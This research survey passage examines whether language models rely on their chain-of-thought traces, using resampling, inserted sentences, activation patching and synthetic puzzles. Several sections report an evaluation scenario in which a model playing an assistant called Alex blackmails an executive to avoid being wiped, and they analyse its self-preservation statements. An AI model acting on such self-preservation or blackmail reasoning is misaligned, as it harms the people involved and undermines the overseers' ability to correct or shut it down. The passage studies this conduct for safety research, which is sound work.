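The score also combines the effect of the error with the effect of the missing text, since it compares a shortened, corrupted trace with a complete one. For Gemma on PrOntoQA, the average loss was −52%, so the correct answer's lead grew when the experimenters corrupted and shortened the trace. They conclude that this model's reasoning was a justification after the fact. But the question contains all the facts and rules, and the model may have solved the problem again from there. Testing the model on the question alone would show whether it could, and a comparison with an uncorrupted trace cut at the same step would isolate the effect of the error. For this study, deleting the later text probably explains more of the disagreement than the format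 of the traces does.

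## Inserted sentences compared with sentences the model resamples itself

In the experiments so far, a person, a script or a second model wrote the false numbers, corrupted steps and wrong answer lines, so a weak effect might only mean that the inserted text didn't fit the trace. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes the replacement itself. The experimenter cuts the trace just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there many times, which produces alternative sentences, each followed by its own reasoning and answer.

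### Measuring a sentence by rerunning the trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence $S_i$, they compared two sets of 100 continuations. In the first set, the model continued after $S_i$. In the second, it continued from just before $S_i$ and wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place.

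They measured the difference between the two sets of answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ with the original sentence, and $p'(a)$ the share with a new one, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose 80% of runs reach the right answer with the original sentence and 60% without it. If we classify answers only as right or wrong, the divergence is $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}\approx0.10$. A drop from 80% to 78% would give about 0.001.

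The new sentence often repeats the old one in other words, which hides the effect of its content. Suppose the model is right in 80% of runs after the original sentence or a similar one, but in only 30% after a different one. If 90 of the 100 new sentences are similar to the original, overall accuracy is $0.9\times80\%+0.1\times30\%=75\%$. The sentence seems to be worth 5 points when its content is worth 50. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the runs in which the new sentence differs from the original:

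$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the answer after resampling, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". A second program converts sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so half of all replacements count as different regardless of what they mean. Two calculations that differ in only one number may well count as the same. The filter can also leave very few runs. Only ten remain in the example, so the 30% figure has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

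Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more effect on the answer than calculations or recalled facts. When the model was instead forced to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations ranked highest. The two methods can disagree, as in a trace where the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model is at first on course to answer 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, after which far more continuations end in 19. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has decided on the conversion but hasn't carried it out.

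Resampling can give a calculation a low score just because the model would have done the same calculation a sentence or two later. A confidence curve based on completed runs can do the same.

As a check, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to measure the sentence's direct influence, whereas resampling also includes influence through the sentences in between. The two sets of scores correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but only weakly (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different effects and blocking attention puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

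### A replacement drawn from the model's own distribution

A stochastic intervention such as resampling sets the distribution of a variable instead of fixing its value. Let $h$ be the question and the trace so far, and $\pi(s\mid h)$ the probability that the model writes sentence $s$ next. A conventional edit picks one sentence and gives $P(a\mid h,s)$. Resampling within a set $M$ of allowed sentences, such as all those that differ from the original, gives

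$$P_M(a\mid h)=\sum_{s\in M}\frac{\pi(s\mid h)}{\pi(M\mid h)}\,P(a\mid h,s),$$

where $\pi(M\mid h)$ is the total probability of the set. Each alternative counts in proportion to how often the model would write it. The replacements fit the preceding text, and only random draws separate the runs, which rules out confounding.

Macar and colleagues used a simple version of this to study hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level computing job. The experimenters generated 500 traces for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. They then measured how the rate of "yes" decisions changed after a sentence appeared.

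The results differ sharply from what correlation would suggest. When a trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" in 99% of cases, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A remark that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate of "yes" by 5.9 percentage points. For another résumé, a reminder that the only question was whether to hold an interview raised the rate of "yes" by 7.5 points. Few readers would have picked either sentence as a reason for the decision.

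### Removing content that keeps coming back

Macar and colleagues used the blackmail scenario to study how persistently a model regenerates deleted content. The model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, and learns from emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

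A sentence's resilience is the number of times it must be resampled before its content stops reappearing. After each resampling, a program looks for the later sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the model resamples from that sentence, and the process repeats until no match remains or it reaches a limit on attempts. In all four models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence.

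The stricter measure of importance uses only runs in which the content is absent from the rest of the trace:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

The ordinary measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan scored higher than the rest, and sentences about self-preservation had the negligible scores reported earlier. At a blackmail rate of 80%, the self-preservation scores would correspond to a shift of two or three percentage points.

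However, whether content returns is something that happens after the intervention, and it may be related to the outcome. Suppose that 60% of runs end in blackmail whether or not the model writes a particular sentence about the affair, so that removing the sentence has no effect. A model that goes on to blackmail Kyle will usually mention the affair again. The 100 runs after removal might look like this (invented figures):

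| | Blackmail | No blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Content returns | 54 | 10 |
| Content stays absent | 6 | 30 |

If the experimenter keeps only the 36 runs in the second row, the blackmail rate is 17% instead of 60%. This drop comes entirely from selecting runs in which the model had already become unlikely to choose blackmail, but it makes the sentence look very important.

Repeated resampling reduces this bias. When the content returns, the procedure resamples from that point, and each new sentence depends only on the text before it. If every run eventually avoided the content, there would be no selection. But some runs may reach the limit on attempts, and those are likely to be the ones whose plans depend most on the content. The measure itself also partly explains the high score for planning sentences, since a model that can't write anything resembling "the plan is to threaten Kyle" can't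 easily threaten him.

The result for self-preservation is more convincing because the bias is probably in the opposite direction. If anything, the model should have resisted less in runs whose traces never mention survival, which would make self-preservation statements look more important than they are. The labelling also made a null result less likely, because plans that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation rather than planning. When the experimenters inserted self-preservation statements, whether handwritten or resampled, the blackmail rate hardly changed.

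The scores are too small to show much about the exact size of the effect. Two sets of 100 runs from the same distribution, with two common outcomes, would differ by about 0.01 by chance alone. Scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are lower than that, perhaps because nearly all runs in many traces ended the same way or because the calculation pooled more runs.

The scores also don't rule out self-preservation as a motive. When the self-preservation statements disappear from the trace, the input still includes the emails announcing the wipe and the instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal processes may not match its text. Rewriting the emails so that Alex isn't under threat would test for this motive more directly.

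### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled doubts

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences from different sources. They inserted sentences that might deter the model from harmful action by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, considering consequences, suggesting an alternative, pausing or questioning the current approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. To get resampled sentences, the researchers had the model write a batch of candidates at the point of insertion and kept those whose vectors were close to the intended meaning.

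Sentences from the first three sources mostly had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing (reporting Kyle's conduct to others). The experimenters chose the five positions in each trace where sentences mattered most, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

A judge model also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the second category, which makes up the rest of each total.

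| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 25% | 65% | 14% | 79% | 9% | 65% |
| Another model | 26% | 64% | 26% | 71% | 24% | 50% |
| Same model, other context | 28% | 62% | 18% | 78% | 23% | 49% |
| Resampled | 11% | 67% | 7% | 87% | 32% | 55% |

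In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan only slightly more often after them. Most of the difference comes from acknowledgments, which followed 21% of resampled sentences and about 10% of the others. The local results therefore only modestly support the claim that resampled sentences steer the model better, and the effects on final decisions are stronger evidence.

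The boundary between the categories is also unclear. In two of the published examples, the model was considering whether Kyle's girlfriend might interfere with the wipe, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." The model dropped the girlfriend idea both times. In one continuation it turned to a colleague's email, and the judge recorded no effect. In the other it turned to the idea of writing to the board, and the judge recorded a change of plan.

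On mathematics problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Yet resampled sentences had the highest average on a separate 0-to-5 scale of local effect (3.84, compared with 3.49 to 3.59), so the strongest source depends on the measure. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, which would help handwritten sentences. Another possibility is that models routinely write remarks such as "let me check" in mathematical traces and then continue as before.

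### Same meaning, different sentences

A model's continuation depends only on the text it has read, so a sentence inserted by an experimenter has the same effect as an identical sentence sampled by the model. If resampled sentences work better than inserted ones, it must be because their wording or content differs.

One likely difference is that the handwritten sentences are less specific than the resampled ones. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere and doesn't identify what is uncertain. The resampled "However, that's speculative" came right after a far-fetched idea and clearly refers to it. Both would pass a filter for doubt, but the second gives the model a reason to drop a particular plan. Filtering by similarity keeps the broad meaning the same, but features such as specificity can still vary with the source.

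The filter may also affect where sentences can be inserted. If the model is strongly inclined toward blackmail at some position and none of its candidates expresses doubt, there is nothing to insert there. Resampled insertions would then cluster where the model was already inclined to hesitate. In the mathematics results, the standard error for resampled sentences was about three times as large as for the others. If the spread of scores was similar, there were roughly a ninth as many resampled insertions, so suitable candidates may have been scarce. A fairer comparison would use only positions where all four sources supplied a sentence. It could also include close paraphrases of the resampled sentences by another model, which would keep the specific content but change which model wrote it.

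Two of Macar and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence's context matters more than its author or its likelihood. In the blackmail scenario, sentences from the same model's other traces did no better than handwritten ones. Sentences built by an automated agent with access to the model's token probabilities also had less effect than resampled ones, perhaps because a probable sentence can still be too vague to change anything.

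### Whether models notice the edit

In a conference talk, Macar and colleagues suggested that foreign text has less effect because a model may treat it as "not me" or as "not relevant". The first explanation would require the model to tell its own text from someone else's.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, could tell when their reasoning traces had been altered. They altered half of the traces and told the models that tampering was possible. The models had to say whether a trace had changed, either after reading all of it or while continuing from its first half. Their accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the trace, most results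 on two of the three benchmarks were no better than chance. Models that were not warned about tampering performed at chance.

The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to those of other models, which is evidence against a special ability to recognize their own writing. They did much better when the text was clearly out of place. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of traces on MMLU-Pro. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the text before it, their accuracy at detecting a change was well below chance. A vague remark such as "But I'm not sure" would probably be hard to spot too.

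Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, which may be better at recognising inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 on harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They used only questions on which a model always chose the same option. They started the model's reasoning with text favouring the other option, let it continue, and then asked it whether any of the text had come from elsewhere. Opus 4.5 recognised about 35% of the altered texts with no false alarms, and 95% with stronger prompting. The developer doesn't allow edits to the model's actual reasoning, so they put the altered text in a visible block of the reply, and the figures may not apply to real traces.

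In about half of the cases, Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted argument and moved back towards its usual preference. This resistance was largely unrelated to whether the model identified the text as foreign. In 25% of all cases it resisted without identifying the text, and in 11% it identified the text but followed the argument. Across all models and kinds of insertion, the correlation between identifying the text and resisting it was only 0.08.

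Recognition and resistance also had different causes. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models recognised it much more often, but this had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. This favours "not relevant" over "not me", but more exactly it favours a third explanation, that the model reconsiders the question and arrives at the answer it would normally give. A model does the same when it uses the problem statement to correct an inserted error.

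A model could still respond to text it didn't write in ways that it doesn't report. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read responses written by themselves and by one another. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own text. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Part of the effect arose because unexpected tokens in the input made later predictions less certain. Models relied on a different internal mechanism to say whether someone had supplied the start of their answer, so a model that doesn't report an edit may still have registered it.

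Higher entropy would make continuations after foreign text more varied, which might explain why the foreign text's effects are unstable, but it wouldn't by itself make those effects small. G. and Lindsey also used ordinary responses to simple prompts, and reasoning traces may behave differently.

### Foreign text that models follow

Foreign text can also have very large effects. The sentences that Hao and colleagues inserted to keep Einstein and similar items off a list were stranger than any of the handwritten doubts, but they worked in most cases. The experiment covered 50 requests for lists, with 100 runs per request in each condition. These are the shares of answers that still included the expected item:

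| Model | No inserted reason | Reason based on hatred of humans | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 8% | 14% |

In two of the models, the outburst about hating humans was at least as effective as the plausible reason, and in the third it was nearly as effective. If models discounted text because it looked unlike their own, the outburst should have been the least effective.

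The insertions probably had an effect because each one explicitly instructed the model to leave the item out. The version about hating humans said "must" and repeated the instruction at the end, while the plausible version said "should" and gave it once. This could explain why DeepSeek-R1 followed the stranger version more often. No insertion gave only a reason, such as a remark that pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reason from the effect of an instruction.

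The text may not have needed to be in the trace either. In a case study with one question, DeepSeek-R1 left Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents whether the text was in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. The model described the omission as its own decision only when the text was in the trace. But the inserted text used the same words, so the model may have been repeating them.

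The task also made the insertion easy to follow. A list of great scientists has no single correct answer, and nothing in the request contradicts omitting Einstein. By contrast, a model can check a false number in a mathematical trace against the question, and a model planning blackmail can return to the emails. Hao and colleagues' text also specified exactly what the answer should leave out, whereas the doubts in the blackmail scenario left the next step open.

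Resampling could hardly have produced this result, because a model that names Einstein in over 99% of its answers will almost never write that it should leave him out. Resampling therefore runs into the lack of positivity that editing avoids. If a thought appears once in 1,000 draws, 100 continuations have about a 10% chance of containing it, and collecting ten examples takes about 10,000 draws. Resampling already requires 14,400 continuations for a single trace of 144 sentences, at 100 per sentence.

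The same limit affects ordinary calculations. In *Thought Anchors*, resampling a calculation produced a different sentence less often than resampling a plan did. If a model copies "24%" correctly from the television question every time, resampling can't show what it would have done with 20%. The answer may depend entirely on that number, but researchers can find this out only by editing the trace themselves.

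## Edits whose correct effect is known in advance

When an edit to a trace changes the answer, the model may have followed the new content, or the edit may just have caused an unrelated error. Synthetic tasks can distinguish the two if a program can compute every intermediate result, because it can then also compute the one answer that follows from an altered result. An unrelated error would rarely produce exactly that answer.

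*Breaking the Chain* (2026) turns this idea into a test with two conditions. Let $\hat m$ be the intermediate result that the model wrote and $\hat y$ its answer. Let $m^\star$ be the altered result, $\hat y^\star$ the answer after the edit, and $C$ a program that computes the answer implied by an intermediate result. The model passes if

$$C(\hat m)=\hat y\quad\text{and}\quad C(m^\star)=\hat y^\star.$$

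The first condition alone would be weak evidence that a model uses its trace, because the model could compute its answer directly from the question and still match the trace.

### Tracking letters through swaps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave models a puzzle with four boxes that hold the letters A to D. The prompt gives the starting arrangement and a list of swaps, and the model writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced the arrangement at one step with a different one, deleted the later steps and let the model continue. Here is an invented problem with four swaps, in which the edit changes step 2:

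| Step | Original trace | Edited trace, if the model follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCD | ABCD |
| 1: swap boxes 1 and 2 | BACD | BACD |
| 2: swap boxes 2 and 4 | BDCA | CADB (inserted) |
| 3: swap boxes 1 and 3 | CDBA | DACB |
| 4: swap boxes 3 and 4 | CDAB | DABC |

A model that uses the edited step should answer DABC, and one that ignores or corrects it should answer CDAB. A model confused by the edit could give any of the other 22 arrangements. Applying the same swaps to two different arrangements always gives two different results, so an edit that the model follows always changes the answer. The television question lacked this property, because a wrong 6% could still have led the model to option D.

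Xin tested 25 versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, including a compressed copy of one model, on 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps. The table shows the results for the post-trained models, except OLMo 2.

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Followed the edit, where own steps were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% | 85% | 86% |
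| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 29% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 73% | 76% |

The versions of Qwen3 without post-training showed the same rise, from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion. This is very strong evidence that the largest models use their reasoning traces, because almost every edited trace ended in the one arrangement that followed from the edit, which general confusion can't explain.

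The models also needed the trace. When they answered without written steps, the ones that could do the task at all were right on 4.1% of problems with four or more swaps, close to the 4.2% expected from guessing among 24 arrangements. Every problem had an even number of swaps, which rules out half the arrangements, so a model that used only this fact could have scored about 8%. On problems with two swaps, accuracy without a trace rose with model size, from 9% to 58% in the post-trained Qwen3 models.

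On ordinary problems, models often correct an inserted error by going back to the question. Here, a model could recover by applying two swaps at once, the one on the edited line and the next, because the trace still shows the correct arrangement one step before the edit. Xin argues instead that the model would have to silently redo every swap from the start. Qwen3-14B could do two swaps without a trace more than half the time, yet it almost never returned to the true arrangement. It therefore had an alternative to following the written arrangement, which makes the evidence that it uses the trace somewhat stronger than Xin suggests.

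The traces in this experiment were unusually rigid. The model learned the format from three worked examples, Qwen3's separate thinking mode was off, and every line had the same layout. A model that has learned to continue such a list may follow the last line more strictly than it would follow a sentence in an ordinary trace. Xin notes that models larger than 14 billion parameters might learn to do more swaps internally and then rely less on what they write.

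### Does the score measure use or ability?

Across the 25 models, the share of edits a model followed correlated with its step accuracy at $r=0.99$. Xin concludes that reliance on the trace depends mainly on how capable the model is. But a model has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly to reach the predicted answer, so this share would rise with ability even if all the models relied on their traces equally.

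Suppose a model always works from the last written arrangement and performs each swap correctly with probability $p$. For an edit at step $m$ of $k$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{own steps correct up to the edit})=p^m,\qquad P(\text{follows the edit to the end})=p^{k-m}.$$

If the edits are spread evenly along the traces, these two quantities have the same average. With $p=0.9$ and an edit in the middle of 12 swaps, both are 53%, so this model misses almost half of the predicted answers even though it relies completely on its trace.

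Xin recognises that the correlation could arise this way, so Xin also separately analysed problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models with a step accuracy of at least 50%, larger models still followed edits more often (rank correlation 0.80). Xin takes this to mean that smaller models depend less on their steps even when they get them right.

The check doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the steps before the edit, but following an edit requires getting the later steps right. It also selects for early edits, because a weak model rarely gets many steps in a row right. Most of the weak model's cases that pass the check therefore have few steps before the edit and many after.

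Qwen3-0.6B without post-training followed the edit in 16% of cases, returned to the true arrangement in 4%, and ended up somewhere else in 77%. Among runs that ended in one of the two computable answers, it followed the edit about 80% of the time, the post-trained version about 85%, and the 14-billion-parameter models nearly always. The tendency to follow the edit may really increase with model size, but by far less than the rise from 16% to 97% suggests. A cleaner control would have each model continue from the same step with the true arrangement and compare how often it finishes correctly.

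Ability probably also explains the one large effect of post-training. Where their own steps were correct, Qwen3 models with and without post-training differed by less than 3 percentage points in how often they followed edits, from 4 billion parameters upwards. At 1.7 billion, the post-trained model followed 86% of edits and the other followed 58%, but the post-trained model was also better at the steps themselves, with 93% accuracy against 53%.

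### An earlier warning about accuracy

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, using three families of open models and the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In this comparison, matching answers with and without a trace count as a sign that the trace doesn't matter.

They found that some weak models often chose the same letter whatever the options said. Such a model gives matching answers with and without a trace, but this reveals nothing about the trace. To correct for the habit, they divided by the share of questions on which the model repeated its letter after they had shuffled the options:

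$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{same answer with and without a trace})}{P(\text{same letter after shuffling the options})}.$$

After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score, up from 2.5%, and more accurate models appeared to rely less on their traces. Bentham and colleagues therefore advise against using the measure to assess faithfulness.

The formula partly builds in this relation. With four options, a model that always chooses A scores $1/1=1$, and one that guesses at random scores $0.25/0.25=1$. A model that is always right, with or without a trace, chooses the correct option wherever it is moved, so it repeats its letter only a quarter of the time and scores $1/0.25=4$. The figure of 74% therefore overstates the case against the original measure, but the basic objection that correct answers always match still holds.

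Xin describes the correlation of 0.99 as confirming this earlier finding, although the two relations run in opposite directions. More accurate models seem to rely less on their traces when answering multiple-choice questions, because they can often answer those without a trace. They seem to rely more on their traces in the swap puzzle, because solving it accurately mostly means reading the last arrangement and updating it correctly. Neither measure can rank models by how much they use their traces unless it also accounts for what each model can do.

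Correctness can also confound judgments about single traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested automatic measures on a benchmark of traces that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. A wrong answer alone predicted the label "unfaithful" with an AUC of 0.70. None of the algorithmic measures did better, though a language model prompted to judge the traces did.

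One of those measures removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer. Used as intended, it had an AUC of 0.35, worse than chance. Among traces with correct answers, the average change was 0.23 for those people had labelled faithful and 0.41 for those they had labelled justifications after the fact. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again. People who read a trace can't see whether the answer depends on it, so the measure may still detect whether the model uses its trace, even though the results don't match their labels.

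### Patching the activations at a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, combined predictable answers with activation patching. This method runs a model on two inputs and replaces some internal activations in one run with those from the other. The text in the patched run stays the same, but the model computes its later output from the replacement activations.

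Their task is a chain of lookups among made-up names. Suppose the prompt contains three facts:

- The guardian of Dorvo is Mipla.
- The neighbour of Mipla is Tesk.
- The neighbour of Runda is Galp.

The question asks for the neighbour of Dorvo's guardian. The model names the guardian, Mipla, in its first step, then finds Mipla's neighbour, Tesk, and gives that as its answer. In a second run, the prompt makes Runda the guardian, so the model names Runda in its first step. The experimenters save one layer's activations at the word "Runda" and use them to replace those at "Mipla" in the first run. The trace still reads "Mipla", but if the model uses the activations at that word for its next lookup, it will answer Galp, Runda's neighbour.

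The experimenters built 250 problems with two to six lookups. They kept the ones that a model had solved in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. As a comparison, they also changed the name in the text of the step, deleted what followed and let the model continue. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches at layer 8 of 36 where the layer matters:

| Intervention | Gave the predicted answer |
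|---|---|
| Change the name in the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and have the model write a new trace | 83% |
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations into a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

In a further control, they patched in a name from a different problem, one that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so the patches didn't usually work by making the model repeat whatever name was patched in.

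These results are much easier to interpret than a general change in performance because they can be checked against a predicted answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserted activations from runs with a written trace into runs without one, on 32 arithmetic word problems. Activations from a different question's trace also improved performance somewhat, so an improvement alone can't show that the model used the content of the trace.

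### Does editing the text overstate use?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, and that results from such edits are best treated as upper bounds. When they compared text edits with patching on the same steps, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it could also mean that patching understates how much the answer depends on the steps.

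Their own control points that way. They describe the 83% for patching the fact in the prompt as the most that patching could achieve, and text editing exceeded it. Suppose that the model used 88.2% of its steps, as the text edits suggest, and that a patch succeeds in 83% of the cases where it should. Patching would then give the predicted answer in

$$0.882\times0.83=73\%$$

of cases, slightly less than the 76.9% observed. The two failure rates may not be the same, since after a patch to the prompt the model has to write the whole trace again. But the numbers give no reason to think that 88.2% is too high. Patching a step reached 93% of the supposed maximum ($76.9/83$), although the paper puts this at about 96%.

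Patches can also fail for technical reasons. Names can be up to three tokens long. When two names differed in length, the experimenters aligned them at their ends and cut off the excess, so replacing a three-token name with a two-token one leaves part of the original in place. Comparing the two methods only on names of equal length would show how much this matters.

Even a well-aligned patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where the tokens that follow can still read it. The model then receives two conflicting names for the same step. A patch at the very bottom of the network would avoid the conflict, but it would amount to changing the word itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose layer 8 for their main result because patches in earlier layers come close to such a swap. This choice keeps the two methods distinct but makes the patch a less complete version of the same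 change.

The effect of patching declined in later layers and was gone by layer 20, although the model still depended on the step. By then, information from the step had presumably already reached later tokens through earlier layers. A low rate at one layer therefore isn't enough to conclude that the model didn't use the step.

An edited step contradicts the facts in the prompt, and the model can detect this. But any effect of the contradiction would probably be to prompt a correction, which would lower the rate for text edits rather than raise it.

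The gap between the methods was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text editing is most misleading on easy problems. However, the gap narrowed because text editing did worse on long problems, while patching succeeded in 75% to 79% of cases at every length. Text editing would do worse on long problems if the model sometimes made mistakes in the lookups after the edit. Patching's flat rate could mean that technical failures limited it at every length, but the model's later mistakes should still have lowered that rate somewhat on long problems.

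For Qwen3-1.7B, patching gave the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two lookups but 30% with six. The researchers infer that the smaller model's trace becomes mere narration as problems get harder. The rate for text edits was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so it must have fallen a lot too. Some of the decline probably comes from the model failing to complete the altered chain, as with the small models on the swap puzzle.

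Changing the text tests use more directly than patching, which tests only whether the model reads a step's content from a particular place and depth in the network. Both methods indicate that Qwen3-4B used most of its stated steps on this task, though their results differ for roughly one step in nine.

### An audit that found almost no use

A different patching study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the positions of the trace with activations from a prompt that contained no trace, and measured how much the log-probability of the reference answer fell. They compared this with the fall after patching equally many random positions outside the trace. If the two falls are $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$, their mediation index at a given layer is

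$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}}-\Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}}+\Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

apart from small thresholds that prevent division by tiny numbers. An index of 1 means that only the trace positions mattered.

On 20 prompts from StrategyQA, the average over all layers was 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B. The highest value among the 11 models was 0.123. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that low values may mean the model bypasses its trace, but several features of the design make this hard to conclude.

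The experimenters supplied the traces instead of having the models write them. For StrategyQA, they assembled the traces from the dataset's own facts, sub-questions and evidence, followed by the reference answer, so the test measured how strongly supplied background text supports a given answer. On TruthfulQA, the index was close to zero for almost every question, but the trace consisted only of the sentence "Let's think step by step," which contains no reasoning for the model to bypass.

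The comparison positions are also not a true null control, because they can include words of the question. If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.30 and patching the control positions lowers it by 0.40, the index is zero even though the trace affected the answer. The replacement activations are another problem, because the prompt without a trace is shorter and has no natural counterpart for many trace positions.

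Averaging over layers lowers the index further. If a model reads the trace in only 4 of 36 layers, the average can't exceed $4/36\approx0.11$. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might read the trace in early layers and store the information at other positions, so that patching the trace in later layers would have no effect. In the lookup experiments, the effect of patching did decline with depth.

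StrategyQA also differs from the lookup task because Qwen3-4B may know enough to answer many StrategyQA questions directly. The lookup questions use made-up names, so the model can't answer them without following the chain. But the experiment never tested traces that the model had written itself, so the zero in this audit isn't good evidence that the model ignores its own traces, even on StrategyQA.

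### Testing the measures on models with known reasons

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no measure of faithfulness can be a gold standard while the model's actual reasoning is unknown. One solution is to give a model a known reason for its answer and test whether a measure detects it.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses knowledge editing, which changes facts a model has learned. In one example, the model is asked whether Rihanna is a singer. One version has been edited to represent her, falsely, as a researcher, and another as a lawyer. Both answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" should therefore be faithful for the second version and unfaithful for the first.

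A good measure should give the matching explanation a higher score than the other one. Over $n$ such pairs, the measure's diagnosticity is

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the matching explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if it scores lower. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

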